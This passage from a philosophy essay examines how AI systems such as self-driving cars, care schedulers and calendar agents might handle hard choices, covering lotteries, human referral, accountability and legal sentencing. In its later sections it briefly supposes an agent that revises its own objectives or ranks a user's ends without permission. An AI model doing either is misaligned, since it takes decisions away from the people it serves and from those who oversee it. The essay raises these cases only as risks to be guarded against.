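Wang objects that people often cannot answer in time. If a passenger needs four seconds to look up, understand the question and reply, a car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 60 metres before the answer comes. By then it has either overtaken the cyclist or stayed behind. Wang points out that handing every hard choice to the passenger would defeat the purpose of self-driving and could be dangerous.

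Chang can accept some of this. She rules out tossing a coin because of how the options relate to each other, but she recognises that people may have other reasons to choose arbitrarily, such as saving time. A car that has no time to ask could therefore act at once. Her proposal then gives little guidance for driving, however, because the car has to make such choices continually.

Slower systems can send people more conflicts than they have time to consider. Suppose the home-care system meets 300 conflicts between families a day, and a coordinator needs ten minutes for each one she receives. If the system classifies 5% of them as hard, she has two and a half hours of work a day, and if it classifies half of them as hard, she has 25. In an ensemble like Wang's, the share classified as hard depends on the range of weights the designer permits. If the range is narrow, the coordinator never hears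 about most conflicts.

If the range is wide, the coordinator may start approving whichever family the system lists first. She would then appear to be making the decisions, but the order of the list would determine them. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, warn policymakers against adding a person to a process merely to make up for what an algorithm cannot do. They argue that people and machines working together behave differently from either alone.

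The person asked to decide may also have no settled answer. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) argues that someone whose judgements come from several conflicting values may be unable to give a morally authoritative decision between two options. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), people asked to choose between two patients often refrained from choosing when the considerations were closely balanced. Anyone who refers such a case to a person therefore needs a plan for when that person cannot decide either.

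The system also has to do something while it waits. Suppose an orchestra asks Ruth's calendar agent at 11 o'clock whether she can rehearse on Tuesday evening and wants a reply by noon, but Ruth is teaching until one. If the agent declines by default, her visit to her father goes ahead, and if it accepts, he spends the evening alone. Whoever set the default has made the choice for her, even though nobody ranked care against music that morning.

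Ruth could reduce the number of questions by setting a policy beforehand, such as putting Tuesday visits before rehearsals, for the agent to apply. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2022), in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, doubt that programmed commitments can settle every hard choice. If a designer makes a robot always choose one option over another, the robot may still face a hard choice when the rejected option improves slightly. Ruth's rule might leave it unclear what to do about a rehearsal with a conductor she has admired for years. She can settle such exceptions as they arise, but she needs a way to hear about them and to change the rule when she no longer agrees with it.

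Her authority to make the rule also covers only her own life. A coordinator's personal commitment to washing would not satisfy the lonely woman's family, just as an official's personal commitment would not satisfy untreated patients. Laitinen and Sahlgren compare commitments with a meeting's decisions, which bind people because the meeting has authority. A human in the loop who chooses between families must have similar authority, or apply a rule from a body that has it.

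### Tossing a coin

As with the two groups of patients, a lottery would be a fair way to award the last visit on Friday if neither claim clearly outweighs the other. It would also be quick and cheap.

A coin seems less fitting for Ruth's career, because there is nobody else to be fair to. Wang, like Chang, thinks that people should not settle their gravest hard choices by tossing a coin, though unlike her he sees nothing wrong with tossing one between Lisbon and Barcelona. The objection is easy to overstate, because a toss would not prevent Ruth from committing herself afterwards. She could toss a coin, join the orchestra and then devote herself to it for twenty years. The toss would be an evasion if she used it to avoid thinking about her father, or blamed the coin when he complained.

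The more serious danger for a machine is tossing a coin when the choice is not hard. A system that drew lots among all its undominated options could choose cake over preventing the Holocaust. Laitinen and Sahlgren suggest that a robot might treat the options in a hard choice as good enough, "flip a coin" and move on. They add that it must first be able to recognise hard choices, which requires tracking values reliably. The system can therefore choose randomly among the last few options instead of ranking them, but only after something else has excluded the bad ones.

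Repeated lotteries can also leave some people badly off. Suppose each of 320 families enters five even draws against another family. The chance of losing all five is 1/32, so about ten families would probably get nothing. A fixed rule that put washing first would be worse for the families who mainly wanted company, since they would lose every time. Taking turns would avoid both results if the same families kept facing the same conflict.

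An agent that acts for one person could lead her into the money pump. If Ruth holds the teaching post with the travel allowance and her agent tosses a coin to decide on each new offer, there is a one-in-four chance that two swaps will leave her with the same post without the allowance. To avoid this, the agent needs a record of the options it has already given up.

A language model asked to choose at random may not do so. *Who Gets the Kidney?* found that models showed little of the indecision that people showed, and linked this to earlier evidence that models fail to randomise their moves in games. Designers who want a lottery should therefore use a separate random number generator. They should also state the odds, because giving the sicker patient a 60% chance partly ranks the two claims.

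### Who answers for a random choice

Wang argues that randomising cuts the causal link between an agent's internal states and its actions, and so partly releases the agent from accountability. If a nurse gave the visit to the man because she disliked the woman, the woman's family could object to that motive, which would be absent if the nurse had tossed a coin to decide.

However, the people who set up the lottery remain accountable for it. The family can ask them why they thought the claims were closely matched, whether the draw was honest, and why there was only one visit left. The organizers can answer only if the system recorded the options and the draw. Without that record, nobody could tell an unlucky result from a bad decision passed off as chance.

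Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that we should sometimes welcome it when autonomous machines leave nobody responsible for a choice. A coordinator who had to disappoint one of two people with equally urgent requests every Friday might well be glad to hand the decision over, and that is a good reason to spare her the choice. But the council chose to fund so few visits, and it must still explain why.

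### Whether a machine could resolve the choice itself

Flipping a coin selects an option but leaves the choice as hard as before. Wang defines resolving a hard choice as going from no preference to a preference by deliberating, without learning new facts. People can do this because they can reconsider their ends and change their priorities. If Sartre's student decided after long thought to join the Free French, he would also have changed what he cared about most.

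Wang thinks that an AI agent could not resolve hard choices in this sense even if it could identify them, because no known technology lets an agent change its objectives as people do. He calls this the Resolution Problem. Some systems do modify their own reward models, but they follow learning procedures that people designed for their own purposes. One might reply that people's ends also come from sources they did not choose, such as their upbringing. Wang accepts that our surroundings shape us, but points out that we do not usually revise our ends to serve a designer's purposes.

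Swanepoel and Corks (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agency*, reach a similar conclusion by examining how AI systems break ties. For example, an odd number of neural networks may vote on whether a tumour is benign or cancerous, which ensures that one answer wins. This makes sense because the tumour is one or the other. A vote would also produce an answer in a hard choice, but Swanepoel and Corks argue that existing ways of breaking ties cannot give the system a new reason of the kind that Chang thinks people create by an act of will.

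Laitinen and Sahlgren say that robots lack the necessary "normative powers". A person uses such a power when making a promise or signing a contract, which creates a new duty. A robot may end up doing one thing rather than another, but it has no will to exercise and no personal autonomy that others should respect. Laitinen and Sahlgren also doubt that a robot's designers can use these powers on its users' behalf. Someone who rigs a voting machine exercises power over an election without casting the citizens' votes.

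Even if a machine acquired such powers, that would not mean it should use them on Ruth's behalf. Chang's parents presumably have all the normative powers anyone has, and their child still has reason to choose her own career. A machine that committed itself to Ruth's music might create a reason for itself, but it is hard to see how that commitment would give Ruth a reason to leave her father. The machine would be ranking her ends, and it would need her permission to do so, however well it could deliberate.

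### Sentencing and legal work

McCay, a legal scholar at the University of Sydney, argues in *Apples and oranges* (2025) that incommensurability may slow the automation of legal work, though not stop it. *Apples, oranges and interdisciplinary teams* (2024), his article for Australia's Law Society Journal, uses criminal sentencing as its main example. A judge has to weigh how blameworthy an offender is against how much the community needs protection, and no amount of blame equals a unit of protection. McCay follows the late Australian judge David Hodgson, who thought conscious people could respond rationally to such conflicts without a common measure.

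Developers could train a system on past sentencing decisions, and it would then apply the ranking implicit in what earlier judges did. McCay thinks this might fail in cases unlike any those judges had seen. That worry is reasonable, but it is less clear that the lack of a common unit is the obstacle. People can weigh things without units, as Richardson and Chang argue, and a language model can also write a judgment that discusses blame and protection without stating an exchange rate between them. In sentencing, as in Ruth's case, it matters who has the authority to decide. An offender might accept that a system reasons as well as a judge and still insist that only a court may send him to prison.

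McCay allows that models may improve. In *An incommensurability benchmark* (2026) he calls for a way to measure whether they are getting better at such choices, and suggests something like a Turing test. Such a test could check whether a model rejects sentences that are clearly too harsh or too lenient and recognises when several are defensible. It could not mark answers to the hardest cases as right or wrong, because if two sentences are incommensurable, neither is the correct one. A model that passed would have shown good judgement about which choices are hard, which is most of what a court would need from an adviser.

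### Wang's reasons for and against

Wang sets out what is involved in deciding whether to build agents that can resolve hard choices, but leaves the question open. The main danger is that an agent able to change its objectives might adopt some that conflict with ours. It would need to keep its changes within limits, which he thinks may be hard to set. People would also find it harder to explain the agent's decisions if its objectives kept changing. Some trade-offs should perhaps be left to people even if a machine could make them.

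On the other side, Wang argues that there is some reason to build such agents if there are cases where neither a person nor a random choice is suitable. They might also be better at acting on human values that cannot be traded off at exact rates. He adds that if we ever want to hold AI agents accountable for hard choices, they would have to resolve those choices themselves, because a random pick does not come from anything in the agent that we could hold to account. He calls that condition "a big 'if'", since most philosophers seem to doubt that machines can be accountable.

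The argument from unsuitable cases is weaker than it looks because it leaves out rules people make in advance. A car deciding how much risk to impose on a cyclist has no time to ask its passenger, and few people would want it to toss a coin. But a public authority could hear from cyclists and drivers, then set a minimum passing distance and a limit on the risk to cyclists. The car would apply the authority's ranking, and if several paths met the standard, it could take any of them. The authority could also change the rule after an unforeseen accident. If the car revised its own objectives instead, it might respond in a way that neither cyclists nor drivers would accept.
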